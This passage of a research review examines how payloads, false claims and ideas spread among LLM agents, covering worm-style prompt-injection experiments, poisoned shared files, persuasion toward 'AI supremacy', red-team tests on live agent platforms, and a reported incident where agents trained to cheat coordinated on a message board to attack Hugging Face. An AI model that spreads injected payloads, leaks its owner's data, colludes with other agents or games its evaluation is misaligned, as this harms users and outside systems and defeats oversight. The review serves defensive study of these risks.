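The 2024 experiments used simulated harnesses, but Zhang and colleagues ran AgentWorm, their self-copying payload, on an unmodified release of OpenClaw. Their measurements of individual contacts between agents are the most detailed available. The payload completed its full cycle in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models. A trial counted as a success only if the receiving agent saved the payload in its start-up file, carried out the harmful action after a restart, and sent the payload on during ordinary conversation.

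An affected agent could pass the payload on by sharing a link to a web page, recommending an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or sending the instructions in a direct message.

| Channel | Most resistant model | Least resistant model | All five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 37% | 73% | 51% |
| Marketplace add-on | 53% | 91% | 82% |
| Direct message | 31% | 96% | 55% |

The success rate of direct messages varied threefold depending on the model. With add-ons, four of the five models had success rates between 87% and 91%, so switching among those four would barely have helped. The shared model's contribution to R therefore depends on the channel. A company that chose its model because it resists suspicious messages might gain little if its agents install add-ons that other agents recommend.

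These rates are for a persistent sender, which had up to three attempts per trial, each lasting eight conversational turns. The first attempt succeeded in 22% to 62% of trials, depending on the model, and later attempts added 8 to 24 percentage points. An agent that sees a payload once in a busy channel would probably adopt it less often than the agents in these trials did.

After agents had saved the payload, Zhang and colleagues restarted them five times in each of 90 trials, and the payload was still there every time. The agents repeated the harmful action after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the channel. Restarting an agent is a common first response to odd behaviour, but here it gave the payload another chance to run.

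The researchers then followed 90 chains of agents for up to five hops. At each hop, the payload succeeded 96% of the time through add-ons, 86% through web pages and 74% through direct messages. Add-ons and web pages preserved the text exactly, but in direct messages each agent had to write out the instructions again, which gradually became vaguer and less authoritative. These tests used Minimax-M2.5 by default, the most compliant of the five models, so the others would presumably have produced shorter chains.

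In a test on Hermes Agent, a separately developed platform, adapted payloads infected agents at rates comparable to those on OpenClaw, so the weakness is not specific to OpenClaw's code. Both platforms let an agent edit files that the harness later loads as trusted instructions.

### Spread through files that people share

A payload can spread between agents that never exchange messages. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each simulated person had a personal assistant with a private memory, and the assistants could not contact one another. People asked their assistants to read, write and edit files, then shared those files with other people. An assistant that read a poisoned file could save the payload in its memory and later include it in an unrelated document, which someone else's assistant would read.

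The largest simulations had 30 assistants and ran for up to 60 time steps. Three of the assistants each had a poisoned file at the start. The researchers ran three such scenarios on each of four models, and every assistant in a run used the same model. They counted an assistant as affected once it adopted the attacker's goal. In smaller tests, with 3 to 12 assistants and one poisoned file, they also measured how often reading an affected file changed the assistant that read it.

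| Model | Assistants affected, 30-agent runs | Assistants affected, smaller tests | Readers affected by a poisoned file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 38% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 47% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 85% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 98% | 100% |

Luna's assistants were the hardest to affect, but more than two thirds of their exposures to the payload still succeeded. Limited exposure often restricted the spread more than resistance did. In the smaller tests, a file read by an unaffected assistant had an 18% to 55% chance of carrying the payload, depending on the model. Luna and Kimi also copied the attacker's goal into new files about half as often as the other two models, so assistants reading those files encountered it less.

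The researchers prepared a separate payload for each model. They needed 109 test runs to find a working one for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for Luna, where the search cost only about $199 in model calls. They stopped a search on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs without reaching their target. An attacker needs only one such search when all agents share a model, but would need several payloads, or one that worked across models, to attack a mixed population. The experiment did not test mixed populations.

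The high totals also depended on an outside server the attacker controlled. Affected assistants sent their documents to the server, which returned them with a fresh copy of the payload, so less of it was lost to paraphrasing. In tests without the server on another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one poisoned file affected 21% of assistants, and the payload reached a second hop in 30% of runs. Most of the loss came from assistants that retained the payload but left it out of what they wrote.

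### Why growth was linear rather than exponential

In the 30-agent runs, the number of affected agents rose linearly, by about one every two time steps. If growth had been exponential, the number of new cases per step would have risen as more agents were affected, because each one would have gone on to affect its own contacts.

The schedule of work explains much of the difference. Each large scenario contained about 190 tasks over 60 steps, or roughly three per step for the whole population. An assistant therefore had a turn about once every nine or ten steps, which matches the median generation time of ten steps. Nearly every affected assistant adopted the payload on its first turn or soon after, so the growth curve largely followed the order in which the schedule gave assistants tasks. In Agent Smith, by contrast, every agent had a contact in every round.

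Files also spread a payload differently from conversations. How fast a file affects new readers depends on how often people open it, not on how many assistants the payload has already reached. In one DeepSeek run, a single file that an assistant wrote at step 5 directly affected 14 readers over the next 41 steps. The payload can also start spreading again after a pause, as in one run where infections from one of the three original files stopped for 23 steps and then reached five more assistants.

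The small population is a third reason. Three affected assistants can double only three times (to 6, 12 and 24) before they approach the limit of 30. Assistants affected in the first 15 steps passed the payload to an average of about 1.7 others. With a generation time of ten steps, this implies a doubling time of about 14 steps, so exponential growth would have produced 24 cases after 41 steps. Linear growth at one case every two steps would have produced nearly the same total, about 23.

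Linear and exponential growth would diverge widely in a larger population. If three of 1,000 assistants were compromised at the start, linear growth of one case every two steps would take almost 1,000 steps to reach half of them, while exponential growth with a doubling time of 14 steps would take about 100. The larger fleet would also complete more tasks per step, so there is no good reason to expect the slower rate to persist. The linear result is evidence about small groups with infrequent turns and doesn't show that spread through files is slow at scale.

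A time step has no fixed length. If a step lasts an hour, a generation takes ten hours, and if it lasts a working day, a generation takes two weeks. Users determine the pace in this setting, because the assistants act only when asked. A company that replaced those requests with automatic triggers could shorten the generation time considerably without changing the model or the files.

### Ideas that agents persuade each other to adopt

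Agents can also spread a goal or belief through open persuasion. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this in small coding teams and in longer chains of agents. In each team, six agents worked on a shared programming project for 30 turns. One had instructions to promote an idea, which it could do only by direct message. The researchers counted another agent as affected only if, at the end, its own notes clearly advocated the idea.

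Two of the ideas, whale conservation and the welfare of AI systems, were fairly harmless. The others were the global dominance of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans. The harmful ideas generally spread less. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. AI welfare spread among agents running each of these models except DeepSeek V3.2, whose agents did not record it in their notes. In one whale conservation run, Haiku agents started designing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact researchers.

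Adopting a harmful idea did not always lead to seriously harmful behaviour. Gemini agents that had adopted the idea of AI supremacy often wrote files to preserve it, and some discussed isolating agents that had not adopted it. But they tried to send a command to another system over the network in only one of 20 trials.

The ideas spread poorly when they had to pass through an intermediary. In a second arrangement, the first agent could message only one other agent, which could then message the remaining four. The idea usually failed at this second step, so few agents adopted it. However, Papadopoulos and colleagues had developed these ideas in teams where the first agent could message everyone, so the ideas had not needed to spread through an intermediary.

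The chain experiments tested that ability. Two agents exchanged messages for up to ten turns each, after which the harness erased their conversation and kept only their files. It then paired an affected agent with a new partner. The researchers developed new payloads for this setting, including four with instructions to take an action, such as creating a text file that advertised a cryptocurrency or deleting a user's files. Success fell slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. The weak spread across two hops in the coding teams is therefore not a general limit.

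Agents that saved the payload in their start-up file, which the harness loads into the system prompt, affected the next partner 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere. When the latter failed to spread it, this was usually because they never mentioned it again. Since 88% of affected agents used the start-up file, the average was about 50%. At that rate, spread sustains itself once each affected agent meets more than two new partners.

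A payload can also keep spreading while its meaning changes. After several hops, one message about American dominance became a note about how much agents depend on Linux systems. A monitor that checked only for the original idea could miss the later versions. This drift is also a disadvantage for an attacker. The payloads that best preserved their content included a request that agents copy them word for word.

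Resistance depended on the payload as well as the model. In the chains, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action payloads, and the researchers failed to develop even a benign one that worked on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. But GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding teams, was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, the model on which most of these payloads were developed. A model that appears immune in a limited search may only be harder to attack. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the search with GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no success for a long stretch before it found a payload that spread.

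Agents without a task or a defined role were easier to affect, while affected agents with work to do often did not pass the payload on. Agents also acted more cautiously when their instructions described the contact between them as a social network. On a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the same development method produced no successful payload of the ordinary kind. Another payload spread moderately well on Gemini 3 Flash, but it relied partly on a conventional program that overwrote the agent's start-up file.

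The easiest protection to add in the study by Papadopoulos and colleagues was a paragraph in the start-up file warning about self-spreading patterns of thought. It reduced infection almost to zero, even when the researchers tried to develop new payloads against it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded its affected partner to remove the payload. A common harness helps here, because a company could add the warning to all 1,000 of its agents at once. But these payloads contained open requests to pass them on, which made them relatively easy to recognise. The warning might do little against a plausible but wrong supplier code.

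### Biases in unrelated text

A warning is also less likely to help when the text contains nothing that looks like persuasion. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied such a case. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, harmless discussions containing specially selected words shifted other agents' preferences for particular animals. Those preferences are easy to measure and do no damage, but a bias in hiring or purchasing could spread the same way, without an obvious payload for a filter to remove.

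This is an effect of *prompting*, in which an agent reads text that influences what it does next. The model's weights do not change. If the harness removed the text from the agent's conversation and memory, the influence should end, although any messages the agent had already sent would remain.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in training, which does change the weights. They gave one model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers, and it also came to prefer owls, even though owls never appeared in the training data. The transfer generally failed when the two models had different base models.

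The dependence on a common base model was found in training, so the two results together do not show that agents must share a model to bias one another in conversation. Agents do not train each other by exchanging messages, so the finding has little bearing on the company's 1,000 agents during an ordinary day. It would matter if the company fine-tuned its email agents on text that its purchasing agents had written. A hidden preference could then pass between them more easily if both had started from the same model. Such spread would take as long as the company's retraining cycle, probably weeks or months, but deleting old messages would not reverse it.

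### False claims and where they start

An ordinary false statement can spread through a team without any instruction to copy it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *From Spark to Fire* (2026) with teams of three or four agents built with six widely used software frameworks. They gave the first agent in each team a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five frameworks, every agent eventually relied on the notice, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89% did. Some teams included a reviewer, which did not reliably stop the error.

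How fast the claim spread depended on the structure of the team. In chains, it moved forward one agent at a time. In teams with a supervisor, the number of affected agents jumped as soon as the supervisor accepted the claim, which happened by the second message in one framework. In teams with a shared conversation, the claim reached everyone within about three messages. The first agent received the notice in its system instructions, which agents have good reason to trust, so these results probably overstate how readily agents would accept a stray remark.

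Xie and colleagues then varied where the false claim started in two frameworks with a supervisor. The infection rate was 100% in both when the claim started with the supervisor, but only 10% in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI when it started with a worker. This is consistent with the hub effect in the mathematical models, here on the scale of a small team. A supervisor can also block a false claim that starts with a worker, provided the supervisor does not accept it.

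How a false claim was presented mattered as much as where it entered the network. When the researchers inserted a plain false claim into the team's messages, it rarely reached the final output in most settings. When they presented it as company policy or an urgent security matter, it appeared in 77% to 100% of final outputs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a supervisor, so one could not have predicted this difference from a diagram of the links between agents.

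The researchers also argue that errors become harder to correct as a team builds on them. The team had accumulated an average of one round of contaminated work when someone intervened at the second step, and 3.9 rounds at the sixth. This is a reason to intervene early, because more contaminated work means more to check. But the number would rise with time even if each correction were equally easy, so it doesn't show that agents resist late corrections.

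As a defence, Xie and colleagues built a filter that sits between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the filter returns it to the sender with the evidence and a request for a correction. Depending on the setting, it also looks up some or all of the claims that it can neither confirm nor reject. They compared the filter with having each agent review its own work.

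| Defence | Final outputs without the false claim | Tokens per usable clean output | Time per usable clean output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 12,700 | 92 seconds |
| Filter, fastest setting | 89% | 21,200 | 150 seconds |
| Filter, balanced setting | 93% | 30,800 | 180 seconds |
| Filter, strictest setting | 94% | 57,600 | 218 seconds |

The strictest setting used nearly three times as many tokens as the fastest for an improvement of five percentage points. These figures are averages that include plain false claims, which are the easiest to stop. When the false claims looked like company policy, the fastest setting kept only 58% of LangGraph's outputs clean. The filter checked facts against a knowledge base that the researchers built. A company without a reliable record of the relevant facts would probably get worse results.

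The defence had to block false claims as well as detect them, because other agents could build on any claim that was flagged but let through. With detection on but the step that held back or returned suspect claims turned off, only 3% of outputs were clean, compared with 2% without any defence. The detection-only version also used more than four times as many tokens as the undefended teams.

### What the experiments varied

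Most of these experiments do not isolate the effect of sharing a model. *Share-Borne AI Virus*, AgentWorm and *Mind Viruses* compared models between runs. Their results show that the choice of model can greatly change the chance that a contact succeeds, and therefore how far a payload gets, but not how much mixing models would slow the spread. Measuring that would require running the same payload through a uniform population and a mixed one, with the same contacts and schedule. Gu and colleagues came closest to this test, but their image worked on both models in the mixture.

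The time units are also hard to compare, because rounds, turns and steps have no fixed length and a hop measures distance rather than time. To predict how fast a compromise would spread in a real deployment, a company would need to combine these success rates with its own records of how often its agents read, write and act.

| Experiment | Models | Population | Channel | Extent of spread | Time unit | Did the shared model vary? |
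|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP | 256 to 1 million | Images in paired chats | Nearly all agents | Chat round | Yes, including one half-and-half mixture |
| Lee and Tiwari, simulated town | GPT-4o | 10 to 50 | Paired conversations | All agents, or almost none without the effect on memory ratings | Turn | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Five models | Single contacts, and chains of up to five hops | Web pages, add-ons and messages | 40–84% of trials, by model | Trial or hop | Between trials |
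| *Share-Borne AI Virus*, large runs | Four models | 30 | Shared files | 60–100% of agents | Scheduled step | Between runs |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, coding teams | Six models | 6 | Direct messages | Harmful ideas spread on some models, benign ideas on nearly all | Agent turn | Between runs |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, chains | Several, mainly Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | Successive pairs | Messages, then saved files | About half of new partners per hop | Hop | Between runs |
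| Xie and colleagues | Six frameworks compared, rather than models | 3 or 4 | Team messages | 89–100% from the first agent, 10–16% from a worker under a supervisor | Message step | No |

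## Tests on live platforms of interacting agents

In a closed experiment, researchers usually create the agents for one test and decide when each takes its turn. Agents on a live platform already have memories, contacts and work to do when a test begins. They belong to different people, follow different instructions, and act on timers set in minutes or hours instead of taking turns in rounds. Researchers can therefore measure spread in real time and observe behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. But they have less control. They can seldom repeat the same week with different models, and on a public platform they often can't tell which model an agent uses.

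### Microsoft's test on a platform of over 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 always-on agents. Each agent acted for a human owner and ran on an OpenAI model (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model). A timer activated each agent every few minutes. The agents could post on a forum, send direct messages, trade goods and spend money. By the time of the attacks, they had weeks of conversation history and reputations that depended on one another's votes.

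In the first attack, the researchers sent one agent in a test group of six a message with instructions to send back its owner's private wallet data and forward the same instructions to another agent. All six agents complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached the platform's action limits. The attack used over 100 model calls, which the agents' owners paid for.

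Each agent passed the message to only one other, so it spread in a chain rather than exponentially. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (2026), a later post by the same team (Huang, Payne and colleagues), reports that the message reached more than 100 agents. Six is more plausible, because an agent probably needed several model calls to find the data, send it, choose a recipient and forward the message, and 100 or so calls would not have been enough for 100 agents.

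In the second attack, the researchers manipulated one agent into posting a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously. They then nudged a few others to vote for the post and comment on it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that posted it wrote 108 of them, and other agents invented supporting evidence. An agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. Microsoft Research does not report how long this took or how many of the 42 agents the researchers had nudged, so it is unknown how much of the spread was spontaneous.

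Two further attacks show why such spread is hard to trace. In one, three accounts controlled by the researchers contacted an agent about an invented audit and named each other as references. Many agents complied with such requests, and one added text from the attackers to its own system prompt. In the other, the researchers asked an agent to collect information about a second agent's owner. The first agent rewrote the request in its own friendly words, and the second disclosed medical details. The second agent could not see who had made the original request, and a filter that searched for the researchers' wording would have missed the rewritten request.

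Some agents resisted. One rejected the audit request, saying that "a chorus is not a credential". Another began to post warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its owner's data. A third wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's most popular posts, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Caution can thus spread through the forum, as false accusations can. But only a few agents developed such habits by themselves, and the size of the manifesto's effect is unclear because Microsoft Research gives no attack success rates from before and after it.

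### How timers and limits set the pace

If an agent reads messages only when it wakes, the waking interval largely determines the generation time. When agents wake at staggered times, a message waits half an interval on average before its recipient reads it. The table applies this to three intervals. Five minutes is an illustrative value for Microsoft's "every few minutes", thirty minutes is OpenClaw's default, and four hours is a typical setting on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents.

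| Waking interval | Average time for six hand-overs in a chain | Time until every agent has read a forum post |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | 30 minutes |
| 4 hours | 12 hours | 4 hours |

The same payload on the same model could thus take 48 times as long on one platform as on another. Owners can also change the interval. On Microsoft's platform, one agent forwarded another's private message to the attacker within seconds, which suggests that direct messages could trigger a response before an agent's next scheduled waking.

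The platform also made each agent wait 30 minutes between posts. This limited an agent to 48 posts a day but didn't limit how many agents could read each one. The delay probably did not apply to comments, because the accusing agent would have needed more than two days to write its 108 comments at one every half hour.

Action limits stopped the circulating message without human involvement, but only after all six agents had disclosed their owners' data. The limits therefore capped the resources the attack used without reducing its spread in the test group. A lower limit might have stopped the chain sooner, but it would also have interrupted ordinary work. Even under the existing limit, the message may have used up actions that the agents needed for other tasks.

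### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. Four ran Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and shared a server on the chat service Discord. The other two ran Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a second server. Humans prompted most of the agents' actions, partly because the timers meant to trigger actions automatically often failed. The study gives no attack success rates because it aimed to find weaknesses, and one example is enough to show that a weakness exists.

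In the clearest case of influence between agents, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a "constitution", a shared document that the researcher could keep editing. After the researcher added harmful rules, Ash removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the document to another agent, Jarvis, without being told to. Shapira and colleagues do not report that Jarvis followed the rules, so the case shows that the document reached a second agent but not that it changed that agent's behaviour. If several agents had adopted the document, the researcher could have changed the behaviour of all of them with one edit.

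A false alarm spread faster. A researcher posing as Ash's owner told Ash about an invented emergency and asked it to spread the news. Ash emailed all its contacts, and within minutes several people were asking the researcher about the message. Ash also tried to alert agents on Moltbook but could not, because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason.

Other exchanges were slow. Two agents told to answer each other kept going for at least nine days and used only about 60,000 tokens, few enough to go unnoticed on a bill. Such a loop can also be hard to tell from ordinary use. Before that test, an owner had shut down an agent that seemed to be stuck in a loop, but it later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

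Shapira and colleagues also recorded attacks that did not spread. A researcher tried to get one agent to broadcast a hidden payload to other agents. The agent decoded the payload, recognised it as an attempt to steal data, and refused to send it. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image.

The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, provide the most useful evidence on sharing a model. When a researcher asked both to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, even though they ran the same model and had the same owner. Contact then brought their positions closer. After they read each other's activity summaries, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like manipulation, and Mira said it would stop complying.

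In another test, both agents correctly rejected an email claiming that someone had stolen their owner's accounts. Each checked the claim by asking the allegedly stolen Discord account. They then treated their agreement as confirmation, even though both had relied on that same account.

### Moltbook: rapid growth, much of it human

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within 72 hours of its opening on 28 January 2026. A new network for agents can therefore grow very large before anyone has tested it. But registrations overstate the number of independent participants. The site later claimed 1.5 million agents, which security researchers found belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. They also found that a person could post as any agent. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) counted 90,704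 active agents in the first three weeks, 93.5% of which interacted little with others.

Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. An agent on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, while human prompting makes them irregular. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous, 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human influence, and the rest were unclear. The method can misjudge individual agents, such as one that wakes on schedule but posts only on certain topics. Li also traced six widely reported phenomena, including an invented religion, and found that none started with a clearly autonomous agent.

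A few operators also accounted for much of the activity. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in Li's data. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) found coordinated spam that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. A sudden burst of similar posts on Moltbook is weak evidence of spread between agents, because one person with a script can produce it.

### Exposure to harmful instructions, and signs of copying

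Agents on Moltbook had many opportunities to read harmful instructions. 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days and labelled 18.3% of them harmful. Most of these were toxic or manipulative, and the manipulative category may include harmless posts. A smaller group, 1.5% of all posts, contained explicitly malicious material, such as attempts to steal credentials or get agents to run dangerous commands. At that rate, an agent that read 100 randomly chosen posts would have a 77% chance of reading at least one malicious post.

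Reid and colleagues cite a separate assessment that counted 506 attempts to inject instructions in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from one actor. Moltbook also allowed anyone to edit existing posts without logging in, so an attacker could have changed a post after somebody checked it.

Evidence that agents copied harmful instructions is much weaker. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) searched 370,737 posts for mentions of 47 capabilities, from programming tools to hacking techniques. Mentions doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours. They estimated R at 2.33 for benign capabilities, 3.53 for those with both good and bad uses, and 1.26 for risky ones.

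These values are not comparable with the R of the earlier models. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated them as 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of agents mentioning any capability that had mentioned the one in question by the end. The formula gives a value above one whenever a single agent mentions the capability, so it can't show whether spread sustains itself. Moltbook was also growing quickly, which would have increased mentions even if no agent had influenced another.

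Zerhoudi and colleagues tested for influence by shuffling the times of the mentions. Benign and dual-use mentions were more clustered in time than chance would predict, but risky mentions were not. A mention may also be a warning. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that posts with instruction-like language drew a higher proportion of cautionary replies than other posts. They identified such language with a simple word list, which would catch much harmless advice. Neither team could see whether an agent carried out an instruction, so there is no measured infection rate for Moltbook.

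Yee and Koh looked for copied wording instead and identified 10,323 cascades, in which different agents used the same short phrase. The chance that an agent adopted a phrase rose with the first exposures and then levelled off, which does not fit a threshold model, in which an agent adopts a phrase only after many others have. But phrases as short as two words counted as a match. Agents on the same model may also produce the same phrase without having read each other's posts, so some of these cascades could result from the shared model instead of contact between agents.

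The structure of the conversations made long chains unlikely. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that agents rarely reciprocated interactions. They mostly encountered one another by reading new posts. A payload's spread on Moltbook would therefore depend mainly on how many agents read the post carrying it and whether those agents then wrote posts of their own.

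### Separating the model from the platform

Nobody outside Moltbook can tell which model each of its agents runs on. Owners choose from Claude, GPT, Gemini and others, and the configuration files stay on the owners' machines, according to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026). Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Claude and GPT as the typical choices but don't report what share of agents use each. Yee and Koh note that their dataset does not record models. Researchers therefore can't check whether a phrase or payload spread more easily between agents on the same model.

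Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, got around this by putting thirteen agents of their own on Moltbook for a week. With the same instructions, agents on different models averaged from 92 to 216 words per post or comment. Agents on a single model with different personality files averaged from 9 to 261. Instructions can therefore make agents on one model behave very differently, at least in style. The comparison between models used only one agent per model, and the study did not measure how readily any agent adopted a payload.

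Microsoft's test addresses the question more directly because it measured actual compliance, but it had no comparison group of agents running unrelated models. Microsoft Research does not identify which OpenAI model each of the six agents ran. The group was also so small that all six would have complied about 5% of the time even if each agent had only a 60% chance of complying. Researchers who publish selected case studies are also more likely to include a dramatic success than a failure.

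Including agents that ran a different model could have changed the result considerably. Huang, Payne and colleagues report that in their earlier tests on a simulated marketplace, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were highly vulnerable to injected instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. If half the agents on Microsoft's platform had been immune to the relay message, and each affected agent had chosen one recipient at random, the message would have spread to only one more agent, on average, before it stopped. But the protection would have come from the immune model's resistance, so running only that model would have been safer still.

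In Agents of Chaos, the four Kimi agents were on one server and the two Claude agents were on another. The agents in each group talked mainly to one another, and each group had its own owners, tasks and visitors. Any difference between the groups could have come from these conditions as easily as from the model. Swapping one Kimi agent and one Claude agent between the servers would have been a small first step towards separating the effect of the model from that of the conditions.

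## Case reports of spread among agents on the same model

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents, nearly all running the same internal model, attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The attack happened during a test in which each agent was supposed to work alone, but the agents picked up the plan from one another on a message board they had set up themselves. Nobody sent them a payload, whereas researchers did send one to the agents on Microsoft's platform.

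The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to break in and retrieve a hidden code as proof. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow a break-in. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own environment. But the agents installed software from a shared internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages there.

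| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 17:00 | Some agents start a first message board, which stays small |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent with an impossible task starts the main board and asks for ideas |
| 3 hours after the first message | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 6 hours after the first message | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | One agent finds a first way into Hugging Face's systems |
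| 11 July, about 06:00 | Participation in the attack starts to climb quickly from about 20% |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | The agents gain deeper access, and most traffic on the board concerns the attack |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |

The number of agents grew from one to 53 in three hours, doubling about every half hour. Over the next three hours it rose only to 76, a doubling time of almost six hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of the later growth came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, so these totals can't be used to calculate a reproduction number. Agents also found the board for themselves while searching the store, whereas in most of the experiments an affected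 agent had to pass something to the next one.

Every agent could read the board, but some agents were hubs. About ten hours after the first message, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it its notes, and the new agent began assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

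The timing of adoption is clearer for one small habit, signing messages with cryptographic keys, than for the attack. Some agents began doing this on 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name. The first posted its key at 07:33 and the nineteenth at 09:50, an average of one more every seven or eight minutes. Eight agents had keys after an hour and nine more followed in the next hour, so adoption was steady rather than exponential. It then stopped for the day, possibly because few agents were left without keys.

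### What the agents had in common

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI calls its highly persistent internal model. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of comparable scale according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. OpenAI had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other, according to its technical report, as described in *The inside story on why OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This training was a common cause of a kind, but no outside attacker had altered the model and no dormant trigger had set the agents off.

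The two routes overlapped. Agents with the same training and similar impossible tasks looked for shortcuts in the same place and so found the board, where they read and adopted one another's plans. The case is therefore evidence about correlated behaviour among agents in similar situations. It doesn't show how a poisoned model would behave, because poisoning could give every agent the same hidden rule whatever its task.

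The agents' stated reasons suggest that most joined the attack because it served a goal they already had, and so needed little persuading. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the program that would score them, or access to it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. These counts depend on labels that the investigators did not have time to check closely.

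Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, similarly points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat, so the agents there may have been unusually open to a plan that justified what they were doing. He still concludes that misbehaviour of this kind can be highly correlated, so that when one agent on a model starts, others are likely to follow. But he considers it unclear how strongly the misbehaviour spreads between agents.

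The spread of personal mailboxes shows how hard it is to distinguish copying from independent invention. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox for itself on the crowded board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent ran into the same problem and also made a mailbox, apparently without having seen the first. The earliest clear case of copying came about eight hours after that, when an agent looked at a new mailbox and made its own seven minutes later. A count of mailboxes alone would have made the second one look copied too.

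Agents on GPT-5.6 Sol may have been less likely to join the attack than agents on the internal model. Sol accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in a search for agents that had used the board, or about 10%. It accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack. If both figures are accurate, around three in ten Sol agents on the board joined, compared with six in ten on the internal model. The difference could come from the models, but also from their tasks, budgets or launch times. With so few Sol agents, even a small error in the 5% figure would change the result considerably.

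### Ten hours compared with twenty minutes

Wijk and colleagues followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Participation among them rose from about 20% to over 90%, which took ten hours if the climb began at 06:00 and ended at 16:00.

A threshold model helps to judge whether that is fast or slow. It adapts the economist Timur Kuran's theory of revolutions, in which people hide what they want until enough others have acted. In each round, every simulated agent sees roughly how many others have joined and decides whether to follow. Participation climbs from 20% to 90% in about 20 minutes when all agents have the same threshold for joining, and in about 13 hours when thresholds vary widely. The real agents therefore look more like a varied population than identical copies, even though nearly all of them ran one model.

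The climb from 20% to 90% participation may have taken less than ten hours, because the end point, 16:00, is the time by which most of the board's traffic concerned the attack, and participation may have passed 90% earlier. Reaching 90% of the 533 agents from 20% means adding about 370. If the 100 agents whose motives the investigators examined were the only ones that joined in the busiest hour, roughly 08:00 to 09:00, adding that many would have taken nearly four hours even at the peak rate. The climb probably took between four and ten hours, so 20 minutes is much too short.

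(Wijk and colleagues also describe hundreds of agents switching to the attack around noon, which fits poorly with a peak at 08:00. Some of those agents had perhaps taken part briefly before.)

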